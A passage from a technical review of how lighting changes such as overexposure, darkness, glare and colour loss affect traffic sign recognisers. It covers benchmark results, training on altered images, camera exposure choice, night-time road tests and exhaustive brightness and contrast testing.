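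Darkening by the same number of stops did far less harm. The filter works on finished frames and adds no noise, so even when darkened by nine stops, the letters of that stop sign would be at level 3 of 255 and the background at level 1. Software can bring this difference back by stretching the contrast, and the first system included such a step. A real camera would do worse because, with the noise figures from the earlier example, the difference between a letter pixel and a background pixel at nine stops is smaller than the random error in that difference.

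Temel and colleagues' main result is that severe conditions reduce precision by 29% and recall by 68% on average. These are relative drops from weak starting points. The 68% drop is a fall in average recall from 0.18 to 0.06.

Readers also need the absolute scores to judge whether a car will detect a sign, because the relative drops make the second system look more robust than the first. The second system lost only 22% of its recall on average, while the first lost 80%, but the second found only 7 of every 100 signs in the unaltered videos. The first system found twice as many even in darkened videos.

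The absolute scores are now mainly of historical interest, since recent systems such as Qualcomm's miss far fewer signs, though on different data. But the underlying weakness remains, and in their 2026 benchmark paper, Zhao and colleagues call recognition under glare, motion blur and bad weather a persistent challenge.

### Dependence on colour

Removing colour reduced the first competition system's performance to zero and barely affected the second's. Temel and colleagues conclude that the first system relied heavily on colour and the second did not. This is the most natural explanation, since the shapes and edges of the signs remain visible in grey. However, the first system's opening stage may instead have misidentified the grey frames and applied the wrong correction, which would also have made the later stages fail. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeating the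 test with that stage switched off.

Later classifiers recognised grey signs more accurately. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) trained a small network on cropped signs from a companion dataset, some unaltered and some with colour removal at level 2. Its accuracy fell as colour removal increased, from 87.9% at level 3 to 85.1% at level 4 and 78.8% at level 5. The task was easier than the one in the videos because the network did not have to find the signs first.

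Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, tested recoloured signs. They trained YOLOv7, a detector that finds and names objects in a single pass, on European road images of stop signs, speed limits, pedestrian crossings and traffic lights. The detector still identified a green octagon with the word STOP as a stop sign, with a confidence above 80%. It also identified stop-shaped signs with the letters KFC as stop signs. When they varied the background colour, confidence in stop signs and speed limits fell most as the red channel approached zero. Colour therefore affected the detector's output, but the octagonal shape was enough for it to identify a stop sign.

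This result may not hold for a full recogniser. The detector has only four classes, and stop signs are the only octagonal one, so it could learn to identify them by shape alone. The evidence for its ordinary accuracy is also weak. It found all nine stop signs in the evaluation images, but a detector that finds only 72% of stop signs would find all nine about one time in twenty.

Green paint is also no substitute for green light, which would turn the red background almost black and tint the white letters.

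### Uneven light and combined changes

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the company LatticeFlow examined how robustness testing could work in practice. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested two classifiers trained on GTSRB, the German traffic sign benchmark. One was a large network pretrained on ImageNet, with 99.0% accuracy, and the other was a smaller network trained from scratch, with 97.4%. The researchers searched each permitted range for settings that made a classifier mislabel an image, and reported the robustness score over the images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly.

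Both classifiers had robustness scores of at least 93.9% for uniform changes in brightness and hue. The larger network was 99% accurate on the 12,630 unaltered test images, misreading about 126. At a robustness score of 93.9%, some setting in the range would cause it to misread about 760 more.

The classifiers did much worse when Berghoff and colleagues brightened some parts of an image and darkened others than when they changed the whole image uniformly. Light on a real sign often varies in this way, because surfaces reflect it differently. The gap may be due to training, since Berghoff and colleagues had trained both networks with random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue that applied to the whole image, as in the uniform test. They also found clusters of failures by the smaller network in direct sunlight and in very dark images.

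Berghoff and colleagues also changed two factors at once. The robustness score was 94.7% when they shifted the sign, 93.0% when they rescaled it, and 85.5% when they did both. If the two kinds of failure had been independent, the combined score would have been about 88%. Most of the other pairs they tried also lowered the score.

Robey and colleagues found a much larger effect of lighting in photographs of house numbers. They trained a network on photographs that were either dark or low in contrast, and tested it on bright, high-contrast ones. It read 54.9% of the digits correctly. In a second experiment, the test photographs were washed out, with more brightness but less contrast than the training photographs. Accuracy was 13.6%, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. Stray light on a dirty windscreen produces this combination, so a test that varies brightness and contrast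 separately may miss a common condition.

Testing all pairs of conditions is manageable when there are only a few conditions. With 12 conditions at five levels each, there are 66 pairs and 25 combinations of levels for each pair, so every image needs 1,650 altered copies, compared with 60 when each condition is tested separately.

### The strength at which detectors first fail

*Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) compares four pretrained detectors by their average first failure. Pettersen and Zhu applied seven filters to 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from a general photo collection. They raised the filter strength in steps of 2.5% until the detector's answer differed from its answer on the unaltered image, and checked only the object it had recognised best.

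Under brightening, Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, gave the same output on every image up to full strength, while the output of two versions of YOLO, a faster single-pass design, changed at average strengths of only 24% and 25%. The four detectors were closer under darkening, with averages between 88.5% and 98.8%. The newer YOLO version was slightly better than the older one under brightening, darkening and sun flare, but slightly worse in shadow, where both failed at around 20%. A newer model therefore still needs to be tested under each condition.

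Some of these failures may be artefacts of the scoring. A street image contains many objects, and if brightening makes a different car the best-recognised one, the method counts a failure even though the detector still detects both cars. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that considering only a single object may have caused errors. The images also show traffic in general, so the figures provide little evidence about reading signs.

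The detectors' average confidence hardly changed over most of the range of brightening, darkening, flare and shadow, although the YOLO detectors had already changed many of their answers under brightening. If those changes were real mistakes, a car could not rely on a drop in confidence to detect them.

Pettersen and Zhu suggest using the average strength at which a detector first fails as a limit for safe operation. For example, Faster R-CNN first failed at an average fog strength of 70%, and they infer that relying on it becomes dangerous above that strength. An average is a poor safety limit because many images fail at much lower strengths. In two of their detector and filter combinations, the standard deviation exceeded 30 percentage points. A safety limit should come from the earliest failures, for example the strength that 99% of images withstand, and estimating that takes far more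 than 100 images.

They also conclude that the detectors can work at night, because darkening caused few failures below about 90% strength. But darkening a daytime photograph does not reproduce a night scene, and Mishra and Lone's recognisers, trained on daytime images, failed almost completely on real night images.

### Training on altered images

When altered images reveal a weakness in a model, engineers usually add such images to the training set with their original labels. Robey and colleagues extended this idea to changes that are hard to write as a formula. They trained a generative network on two sets of unlabelled images, one dark and one bright. The network learned to separate an image's content, such as which sign it shows, from its style, and to combine the content of a dark image with a bright style. The resulting function G(x, δ) takes an image x and eight numbers δ and returns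 a brighter version of the same sign.

They then trained the classifier to make this quantity small:

average over labelled images (x, y) of [ the largest value over δ of loss(f(G(x, δ)), y) ]

Here y is the correct label, f is the classifier, and the loss measures how far the classifier's scores are from the correct answer. For each image, training adjusts the weights to improve the classifier on the style it handles worst. Finding the true worst case is too slow, so one variant draws several styles at random and keeps the worst, and another searches step by step in the direction that increases the loss. A third variant trains on several random styles without searching for the worst.

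*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a dissertation that appeared online in 2025, includes a night-to-day test on GTSRB, in which models are trained on dark images and tested on bright ones. The experiment dates from 2020.

Its results differ between accounts. The dissertation's text gives about 50% for ordinary classifiers and an improvement of 10 to 20%. Its table gives 65.0% for ordinary training and 74.8% to 82.0% for the variants of the new method, a gain of about 10 to 17 percentage points, or 15% to 26% of the starting score. Even the best variant misread nearly one bright sign in five. In the 2020 paper, the corresponding test starts at 40.3% and ends between 48.3% and 64.8%, a gain of 8 to 24.5 points. The training helped in all three accounts, but the starting scores range from 40.3% to 65.0%, so none of these results should serve as a reference value for the benchmark.

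The benefit was partly specific to the change the network had learned. The dissertation reuses the brightness function from the German signs to train classifiers on a different sign dataset. On darkened signs, accuracy rose from 47.6% to between 67.8% and 73.0%. On overexposed signs, accuracy started at 66.0%. Three of the four versions of the method changed it by less than one percentage point, while the fourth, the step-by-step search, raised it to 72.8%.

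Robey and colleagues found that ordinary training on altered images worked poorly when the same change was stronger. A network trained on clear signs and signs in level 2 haze classified 55.2% correctly at level 3 and 47.5% at level 5. A network trained with a learned haze function reached 83.9% and 70.1%, without needing labels for the hazy training images. Learning how a condition varies seems to have helped more here than training on examples at one fixed strength.

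AugMix, a popular alternative, trains a network on random mixtures of standard image alterations. Hu and colleagues found that it improved ResNet50's accuracy on images with altered brightness. Robey and colleagues, however, report an accuracy of only 0.56% for AugMix on brightened photographs in 50 classes. Guessing would give 2%, which suggests a fault in the experiment, so this figure should not count against AugMix.

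Pettersen and Zhu tested detectors that a student racing team had trained to find the cones along a track. Training with images altered in the same seven ways as in the test raised the average point of first failure from 83.9% to 89.6%. For sun flare it rose from 65% to 92.5%, and for brightness from 86.7% to the maximum. But all the retrained detectors did worse in snow than the original, and more rounds of training, including one with real images of bad conditions, brought no further overall gain. The retrained detectors had also seen extra images of orange cones, so the altered images may not explain all of the improvement.

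A detector that gets the maximum score on images altered with a filter it was trained on may have learned to handle that filter without becoming much better in real light. Testers can check for this by testing on changes left out of training, such as training with brightness shifts and testing with exposure changes, or training with filters and testing on photographs taken in real light. If the gain disappears in these tests, the detector has mainly learned to handle the changes it was trained on.

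### How well a filter imitates a camera

Brightening a finished 8-bit image to simulate overexposure clips detail that a car camera with a wide dynamic range might have kept, which makes the simulation too harsh. Darkening the image to simulate low light is too mild a test because it leaves out the extra noise of a dim exposure. A good score under simulated darkness is therefore weaker evidence of real-world performance than a good score under simulated overexposure.

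Another obstacle is that strength settings often don't correspond to anything measurable on a road. Temel and colleagues set their five levels by eye. Their noise settings were 20, 40, 60, 70 and 71, so the last two levels are almost the same. Their shadow was a regular pattern of vertical stripes. Pettersen and Zhu say that users must first match the strength of each filter to measured conditions, such as the visibility range in fog, before its failure points can serve as limits.

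The amount an image has changed only partly predicts the loss of recall. Temel and colleagues subtracted each original video from its altered copies and analysed the differences by spatial frequency, which separates broad areas from fine detail. The average size of these differences tracked the loss of recall fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But the frequency patterns don't distinguish lost detail from faint detail. They were almost identical for overexposure and darkening, even though overexposure reduced average recall by 92% and darkening by 41%.

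For exposure, at least, engineers can express the filter's strength in a physical unit, the stop. They can photograph a sign at several known exposures, apply the filter to the middle one and compare the results with the other photographs pixel by pixel. If the filter reproduces the photographs up to two stops but not beyond, they can use it on thousands of other images within that range and test larger changes with a real camera.

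Some findings hold even with a crude filter. If a recogniser misreads a slightly brightened stop sign that any person can read, it has a fault, even if no camera would produce exactly that image. Comparisons between recognisers are also fairly reliable when all receive the same altered images and none has trained on the filter. A claim that a recogniser will work on a real road in low sun needs more support, because it depends on how closely the altered images match what the camera will record there.

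## Measuring recognition with real cameras and on real roads

A brightening filter produces the same picture whether the extra stop of brightness is meant to come from a longer shutter time, a wider aperture or higher gain. Real photographs taken in these three ways differ in blur and noise, and the camera's image processor then handles each one differently, for instance by smoothing the noisiest one more heavily. Testing with real photographs captures these differences, but it takes a lot of work because someone has to take every photograph and record what it shows.

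### The same pictures at many camera settings

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, photographed images that were already labelled, so they did not have to label each photograph by hand. They showed 2,000 images from a 200-class subset of ImageNet on a large screen in a dark room, with two ceiling lamps either on or off, and varied the camera's shutter time, aperture and gain (ISO). The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. Its test half covers 1,000 of the images at 27 manual settings, which combine three ISO values from 250 to 16,000, three shutter times from 1/4 to 1/1000 of a second and three apertures from f/5 to f/16. The brightest combination gives about 17 stops more exposure than the darkest.

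Many of these settings are unusable, so accuracy varied widely. ResNet50 classified 86.3% of the original images correctly. With the lamps on, its accuracy was 79.0% at its five best settings and 4.5% at its five worst. With the lamps off, the figures were 78.5% and 6.2%.

Surprisingly, ResNet50 got only 32.2% of images right with automatic exposure, less than its 50.2% average over all 27 manual settings, including the very poor ones. The best manual setting beat automatic exposure for all eleven networks in the study, by 9.9 to 47.9 percentage points.

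Part of this gap probably comes from the set-up, since a glowing screen in a dark room is a difficult scene for an exposure meter. The successor dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, supports this explanation. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) took 192,000 photographs of objects that reflect light instead of emitting it, under six lighting settings. The table gives the average accuracy of twelve networks on both datasets, in percent. These networks averaged 90.7% on the original images.

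| Choice of camera setting | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| average over the manual settings | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| automatic exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| best single setting for all images | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| best setting for each image | 95.4 | 77.3 |

With reflecting objects, automatic exposure beat the average manual setting for every network, but it was 24 points behind the best single setting. The last row is an upper bound that no real camera could reach. There, an image counts as correct if any one of its 27 photographs gets the right label, even by luck, so the result can exceed the accuracy on the originals.

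Automatic exposure did keep accuracy steadier when the lighting changed. When Baek and colleagues kept a manual setting fixed and switched the lamps on or off, the accuracy of four networks changed by as much as 12 to 18 points. Under automatic exposure, it changed by only 2 to 4 points.

None of these photographs test traffic sign recognition, and a car camera has a wider dynamic range and its own exposure control, so the gap will not be the same size for sign recognition in a car. But an engineer can't assume that a camera's automatic exposure is the one at which its recogniser is most accurate. Photographing the same signs at the automatic exposure and at several exposures above and below it would show how much accuracy is lost by using the automatic one.

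### Digital alterations as preparation for real ones

Training on digitally altered images is easy, so it matters whether it also improves recognition in real photographs. Baek and colleagues trained ResNet50 further on a small set of images in several ways, then tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of digitally altered images, and on their own photographs. The training used simple alterations, which changed colours and reduced the number of tones, and two advanced methods, AugMix and the similar DeepAugment.

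| Added to the training | Accuracy on digitally altered images (%) | Accuracy on real photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| only cropping, resizing and flipping | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| simple digital alterations | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| simple and advanced digital alterations | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| real photographs at varied settings | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| real photographs and all digital alterations | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Training with the full set of digital alterations raised the score on the digital test by 6.4 points but lowered it on the photographs by half a point. A team that tested only with filters would have seen only the gain. Training with real photographs raised the score on the photographic test by 6.2 points, but these came from the same camera and room as the test photographs, so the network may have learned more about that camera than about exposure in general.

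One result in the same study seems to contradict this. A ready-made ResNet50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment averaged 61.4% across the manual settings, 11.2 points more than the standard version. But it was also trained on a much larger set of images, so the alterations may not have caused the improvement.

Digital changes did no better when applied at the moment of recognition. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods that adapt CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, to each new photograph. They added digital variants of each photograph with different brightness, hue and saturation. On ImageNet-ES photographs taken with automatic exposure, this lowered the accuracy of all seven methods by 0.3 to 8.1 points. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, the accuracy of six methods fell by less than a point and that of the seventh barely changed.

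### Choosing the exposure for the recogniser

If the camera's choice of exposure reduces accuracy, the recogniser's output could help to set the exposure. Baek and colleagues built a system called Lens that photographs a scene at several settings, runs the classifier on every photograph and keeps the one with the highest confidence. Confidence is the largest of the probabilities that the classifier computes from its scores. The probability of a class with score s is e^s divided by the sum of e^score over all classes. Scores of 3 for "stop", 1 for "yield" and 0 for "50" give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the confidence is 0.84.

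On ImageNet-ES, Lens raised the average accuracy of the twelve networks from 59.8% under automatic exposure to 85.6%. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, it raised the average from 34.2% to 59.8%. A small network with 12 million weights reached 83.5% on ImageNet-ES with Lens, while one with 632 million weights reached 79.0% under automatic exposure. Three methods that instead adapted the network to the automatically exposed photographs lowered the accuracy of the small network ResNet18 on ImageNet-ES from 39.2% to between 31% and 34%, whereas Lens raised it to 73.8%.

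It is less clear how much of this gain comes from choosing a setting for each scene. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, Lens was only 1.5 points better on average than the best single setting, and it was slightly worse for three of the twelve networks. Most of the gain there came from not using automatic exposure. A single setting wouldn't work on a road, where the light varies far too much, and the researchers could identify the best one only because they knew the right answers.

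Time is the main obstacle to using Lens in a car. All 27 photographs take 2.41 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. The 18 quickest take 0.16 seconds, in which the car travels about 2 metres. For one small network, using only these 18 did not lower accuracy on the glowing screen (78.6%, compared with 77.8% for all 27), but it lowered accuracy on the reflecting objects from 39.6% to 31.4%. The 18 photographs have short shutter times, and an object that only reflects light often needs a longer one.

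Keeping the most confident answer also creates a safety problem, because a wrong answer can be chosen over a correct one that has lower confidence. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that networks can be overconfident. A later check that rejects low-confidence answers would also catch less, since Lens has already filtered out most of them.

Im and colleagues reduce this risk by voting. Their system keeps the exposures whose features in the network's inner layers most resemble those of ordinary photographs, makes digital variants of each, discards variants with uncertain predictions and takes a majority vote among the rest. With CLIP, it reached 87.9% on ImageNet-ES and 67.3% on ImageNet-ES Diverse, compared with 82.5% and 61.1% for Lens. They recommend it for static scenes such as surveillance and inspection. A controller like the one by Yan and colleagues, which uses each frame to set the exposure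 of the next, suits a moving car better because successive photographs show the sign at different distances.

### Night-time signs in still images and on video

Mishra and Lone collected their night-time benchmark in six Indian districts with phones and a 60-dollar action camera. It has 11,016 images and 14,044 labelled boards in 41 classes. They included advertisements because recognisers often mistake them for signs. Advertisements make up 30% of the boards, so overall accuracy partly measures how well a system recognises them.

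The usual score for detectors is mAP@50, the mean average precision at 50% overlap. It counts a detection as correct by the same overlap rule as the CURE-TSD-Real test. For each class, the tester sorts the detections from most to least confident and notes the precision each time the list reaches a correct detection of another sign. Suppose there are two stop signs and the detector returns three boxes, which in that order are right, wrong and right. The precision is 1/1 at the first sign and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 83%. If the detector never finds the second sign, that sign contributes 0 and the average is 50%. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all classes, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the detector found 60% of the signs.

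The detectors trained only on daytime images, which scored about 5% at night, failed mainly at finding signs. When Mishra and Lone cropped the signs from the night images, classifiers trained on daytime images still identified 72% to 84% of the signs correctly. Training on night images raised this to between 93% and 97%. These figures cover only the eight classes that the day and night collections share.

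Mishra and Lone's detector estimates a gamma, brightness and sharpening correction for each image before detecting signs. It reached an mAP@50 of 94.5%, compared with 90.1% for the standard detector it builds on. But on a Chinese set of night images it scored 69.2%, seven points lower than a competing detector without this correction.

Recognisers that score above 90% on still images can do much worse on video. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran three recognisers on the uncut recordings from which many of the benchmark's images had come. Their mAP@50 fell by 20 to 30 points, and the one that had led on still images, with 94.5%, dropped to 65.7% and second place. The benchmark excludes frames in which severe glare or blur hid the signs, while the video test includes every frame. Dense city traffic may also have contributed to the drop, since the video figures appear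 to cover no other conditions. The still-image scores may also be too high, because a sign in view for three seconds could supply three images, and nothing in the described split of the data prevents some of them from being used for training and others for testing.

### A camera system on dark rural roads

Mishra, Tailor and Lone also built a recogniser of their own, Edge-TSR, for a small computer of the kind that could sit behind a windscreen. It looks for signs in every third frame and follows them in between. It names each sign from its last five readings and, once it has settled on a name, needs strong evidence to change it. This use of several frames raised accuracy in city traffic from 64.8% to 75.3%. They then compared different night drives:

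| Night drive | Average sign size (pixels) | mAP@50 (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dense city traffic | 115 × 115 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 72.1 |
| rain | 115 × 115 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 72.7 |
| rural roads without street lights | 68 × 68 | 56.6 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that darkness mainly makes signs harder to find, and that the classifier works fairly well on the signs it receives. Precision and recall, averaged over the classes, support this conclusion. On the dark roads, recall fell by 14 points and precision by 7. If the classifier had been the main problem, wrong names should have lowered both by similar amounts. In rain, by contrast, precision fell and recall did not change. The mAP@50 alone would be weaker evidence, because they describe it as independent of the name the classifier gives a sign, but explain one of their other results by saying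 that wrong names lowered it.

Darkness wasn't the only difference between the roads, since the rural signs were also smaller in the image. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, classifiers did worse on very small signs whatever the light. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the whole test set to 87.7% on signs smaller than 30 × 30 pixels, and CLIP's from 95.3% to 93.1%. (They call these signs "low-clarity", but chose them by size and not by lighting.)

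The rural recording is also short, with signs in only 914 frames, or about half a minute at 30 frames per second. If each sign was in view for two to three seconds, the 1,127 labelled appearances come from perhaps 12 to 19 physical signs. A few awkwardly placed signs could explain much of the difference. The recogniser had also trained on still images from the same set of recordings, so its scores on new roads might be lower.

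The team also ran the system during a 55-minute drive over 26 km. It processed 16 frames per second without overheating, but the drive did not test its accuracy.

### A multi-country system that missed more signs by day

Qualcomm's system, which missed 0.67% of signs by day and 0.17% at night, seems to point the other way. The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

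| | Edge-TSR | Qualcomm's system |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | one camera | camera and laser scanner |
| Score | mAP@50, from detections in individual frames | share of signs missed |
| Tracking | follows signs between every third frame | follows signs with a motion model made for approaching cars |
| Compared with | city traffic at night | daytime driving |
| Data from the dark | 7,042 frames of rural road in India | 63,641 night sequences; over 60 countries in all |

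Both results can be true because they are scored differently. A system can do badly on individual frames and still miss very few signs, because each sign appears in many frames. For example, if a detector has a 50% chance of finding a sign in each of eight independent frames, the probability that it misses the sign in all of them is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. Real frames are not independent, since a camera that is dazzled in one frame is usually dazzled in the next, but the example shows how much the two kinds of score can differ. Qualcomm's figure also leaves out misread signs and false alarms, both of which lower precision.

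The laser scanner may help most in the dark, because it supplies its own light, which signs reflect strongly. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* reports that removing the scanner lowered a stricter detection score, which averages over several overlap thresholds, from 65% to 62%. Overall, then, detection relies mainly on the camera. The paper doesn't split this comparison by time of day, so the scanner could contribute more at night.

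The paper gives two explanations for the low miss rate at night. People drive more slowly, which gives the system more frames of each sign, and signs stand out more in headlamp light against a dark background than they do against a detailed one by day. The rest of the data fits the speed explanation. The system missed 0.32% of signs in cities, 0.66% on rural roads and 1.16% on motorways, and it missed fewer in heavy snow (0.27%) than in clear weather (0.52%). A larger share of city driving at night can't be the whole explanation, because the night rate is lower than even the city average.

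Their warning that the night figure may be too low is more important than it might seem. For every 1,000 signs that the human checkers found at night, the system missed 1.7. If the checkers and the system had both overlooked just five more signs for every 1,000 found, the true night figure would be 0.67%, the same as by day.

The comparison doesn't show whether night is harder than day, because Mishra and colleagues have no daytime drive and Qualcomm's better result at night is based on very small numbers. It does show that a system with a laser scanner, many frames per sign and plenty of night-time training data can still recognise signs in the dark. Another system's good result at night isn't evidence that a single cheap camera would work on an unlit road. To find out whether night is harder, someone would have to drive the same cars past the same signs by day and by night, at the same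 speed, and count both missed and misread signs.

### Low sun, production cars and deliberate manipulation

Low sun is the largest gap in these road results. Mishra and colleagues filmed at night, and Qualcomm's breakdown has a category for dusk and dawn (0.36% missed) but none for glare. Zhao and colleagues include backlit signs among their million images but do not report them separately. In their field experiment, they mapped 34 signs along 1.4 km of university roads but did not compare lighting conditions. They cite a dataset of signs in sun glare, which would be a better starting point for testing this condition.

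Production cars are harder to test from outside. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* cites a 2021 field study of systems already on the market. In such a test, testers usually rely mainly on the symbol on the dashboard. If it doesn't appear, the camera could have been dazzled, the detector could have missed the sign, or the software could have filtered it out as not applying to the car's lane. Even a correct symbol could come from stored map data, unless testers use unmapped signs, as in the European approval test. They can then isolate the effect of light by passing the same sign at the same speed with the sun high, with the sun low behind it and after dark.

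People can also manipulate lighting deliberately. Zhao and colleagues cite research that treats this as a practical threat, in which light or shadow on a sign makes a recogniser misread it. An attacker looks for a pattern that causes a failure, however rare it is in ordinary traffic, so a low error rate on natural photographs offers little protection. The relevant measure is the worst result over all the patterns the attacker could produce.

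## How many lighting variations there are, and how many can be tested

Digital photographs store brightness as whole numbers, so some lighting changes produce few enough distinct images for a computer to test them all. Pei and colleagues built VeriVis on this observation. A brightness shift can be any real number, but in an 8-bit image, shifts of 3 and 3.2 give the same picture after rounding. Only the 511 whole-number shifts from −255 to 255 need testing.

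### Trying every brightness and contrast setting

Contrast factors take more work to count. Suppose an image contains only the pixel values 100 and 200, and the software multiplies both by a factor between 1 and 1.02 and rounds the results down. The value 100 rises to 101 at a factor of 1.01 and to 102 at 1.02. The value 200 rises by one at 1.005, 1.01, 1.015 and 1.02. The image changes at only these four factors, so five tests, one at 1 and one at each change, cover every factor in the range.

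Pei and colleagues call these points critical parameter values. For each pixel, VeriVis calculates the factor that would produce each value the pixel could take. It then merges the results into a sorted list and runs the recogniser once for every entry. If any answer breaks the requirement, VeriVis returns the altered image as evidence; otherwise, the photograph is locally robust.

The factor that turns level n into level m is m/n. Both levels run from 0 to 255, so there are at most 256 × 256, or 65,536, critical factors. The true number is smaller because some of these fractions are equal, such as 1/2 and 2/4. This limit applies to images of any size, since all pixels with the same value change together. Rotation moves pixels around, so the number of possible versions grows with the size of the image. Turning an image of 224 × 224 pixels by up to 2° either way gives up to 95,496 versions.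 *Contrast Enhancement Estimation for Digital Image Forensics* (2017) proves that gamma changes also have only finitely many distinguishable settings on whole-number pixels.

Because VeriVis needs only a system's answers, not its weights, Pei and colleagues could test 15 systems: six ImageNet classifiers, four networks that steer a car and five commercial image services. Two of the 12 kinds of change they applied concern lighting: brightness shifts of up to 100 levels in either direction (200 shifts) and contrast factors from 0.5 to 2 (up to 32,512 factors). On a laptop, testing the slowest of the six ImageNet classifiers took 5 seconds per photograph for brightness and just under 4 minutes for contrast.

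All 15 systems failed at some brightness shifts. On average over ten photographs, the six classifiers changed their answers at 22 to 43 of the 200 shifts and at 10% to 26% of the contrast factors.

Pei and colleagues also report that VeriVis verified 31.7% of images for one classifier, MobileNet, averaged over four changes other than lighting: median smoothing, erosion (which spreads dark areas), dilation (which spreads bright ones) and mirror reflection. For brightness and contrast, they give the number of failures per photograph instead.

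### How the count grows

When changes are combined, the numbers of possible variations multiply. If the software shifts the brightness, rounds the result and then changes the contrast, each of the 511 shifted images can produce up to 65,536 others. The table gives upper limits for one photograph, except in the row for ten factors, where the tester chooses the number of levels.

| What varies | Images per photograph | Time at 10,000 images a second |
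|---|---|---|
| brightness | 511 | 0.05 seconds |
| contrast | 65,536 | 7 seconds |
| brightness, then contrast | 33.5 million | 56 minutes |
| ten factors at 20 levels each | about 10^13 | 32 years |
| a separate multiplier for each colour channel | 2.8 × 10^14 | 890 years |
| every pixel of a 28 × 28 grey image, freely | 256^784, or about 10^1888 | over 10^1876 years |

Ten thousand images a second is a generous assumption, since VeriVis tested about 170 a second with its slowest classifier and 5,900 with one of the steering networks. Even at 10,000 a second, testing brightness changes followed by contrast changes on all 12,630 test images of the German benchmark would take 16 months.

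Testing every variation of one photograph also gives no guarantee about the next. A frame taken a moment later shows the same sign slightly larger and in a different place, so many pixels differ, and no brightness shift turns one frame into the other. The two sets of shifted images usually share only the images that clipping has made entirely white or black. The network's 511 correct answers on the first frame therefore don't constrain its scores on the second. In the erosion test, MobileNet passed at every setting on about 35% of the photographs and failed at one or more on the rest. A verified photograph is thus one observation in a sample, and the sample size needed is a statistical question.

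### What "infinitely many lighting conditions" can mean

The phrase can be a claim about physics, about images or about roads, and people often run the three together.

Physical light varies continuously. Belhumeur and Kriegman (1998), in *What Is the Set of Images of an Object*, point out that the set of possible lighting conditions is infinite-dimensional, so no finite list of numbers can describe every condition. Someone with a separate laser for each pixel could make an object look like any picture.

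Ordinary lighting can change an image in far fewer ways. For a matte object without hollows, lit by one distant source, Belhumeur and Kriegman give the image as x = max(Bs, 0), where x is the list of pixel values in linear light and s gives the light's direction and strength. Each row of B gives the direction that one patch of the surface faces, multiplied by how much light the patch reflects. All patches of a flat sign face the same way, so the light scales every patch's reflectance by the same number. Changing a distant light therefore has the same effect on the image of a flat, matte sign as changing the exposure. Images of solid objects vary more, but Ramamoorthi notes in *Analytic PCA construction for theoretical analysis of lighting variability* that images of largely matte ones lie very close to a five-dimensional subspace, so five numbers describe most of the variation.

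Real signs depart from this model because they are retroreflective, trees cast shadows on them and dirty windscreens scatter light. Even a few dimensions can produce too many images to test. For example, coloured light on a flat sign needs roughly one multiplier per colour channel, the case that takes 890 years to test in the table.

VeriVis covers every image that the formula can produce, but it starts from pixel values that the camera has already rounded. Real light varies continuously and changes before that rounding, so a camera might record a slightly different image.

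**There are finitely many digital images of a given size, but far too many to test.** Pei and colleagues illustrate this by counting 256^784 possible images even at the size of a small handwritten digit. That is far more than the number of lighting variations, because almost all of those images are random speckle that no natural light would produce on a sign. Nobody knows how many of them show a readable sign, which would be the useful number.

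**Nobody can list in advance every scene a car may encounter.** In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list factors from their work on self-driving vehicles, including glare, icing, smashed insects on a sensor and regions where stop signs are blue. The list runs to several pages, and they call it "almost certainly incomplete". They also warn that unlikely events happen often to some vehicle in a large fleet, and that factors engineers have dealt with separately can still be dangerous in combination. *Deep Nets* (2018) argues that test sets would have to grow exponentially to represent the complexity of real scenes.

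A faster computer helps test a large finite number of variations, and a proof can cover a continuous range. Neither helps with a case that nobody thought to include, such as a blue stop sign.

### Grids and strongest settings

When engineers can't run every setting, the simplest approach is to test evenly spaced ones, but this is likely to miss failures that are rare. Suppose they try every tenth brightness shift out of 200. If three of the 200 cause failures and are scattered at random, the 20 tests miss all three 73% of the time. If 23 cause failures, which was MobileNet's average, the tests miss them all only 8% of the time.

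The result also depends on how the failures are arranged. Testing every tenth shift always catches an unbroken run of ten or more failures. Pei and colleagues found a simple pattern like this for smoothing, where failures began above a certain strength, but they found no obvious pattern for brightness.

A grid over several factors divides the possible settings into cells, and one test per cell can miss failures elsewhere in that cell. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) reports that, for robot software, a run that visited all 5,075 cells of a grid missed four of the failure patterns identified in the study. Random tests in the same space revealed six patterns, but over four runs instead of one.

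Another shortcut is to test only the strongest settings and assume that milder ones are easier. Wan and Wang (*M3-Test*, 2026) checked this assumption on models that answer typed questions about photographs. They altered each photograph in five ways, including brightness and contrast, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, which gave 400 combinations for every pair of photograph and question. Wan and Wang ran all of them on 1,500 questions, so they could work out what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

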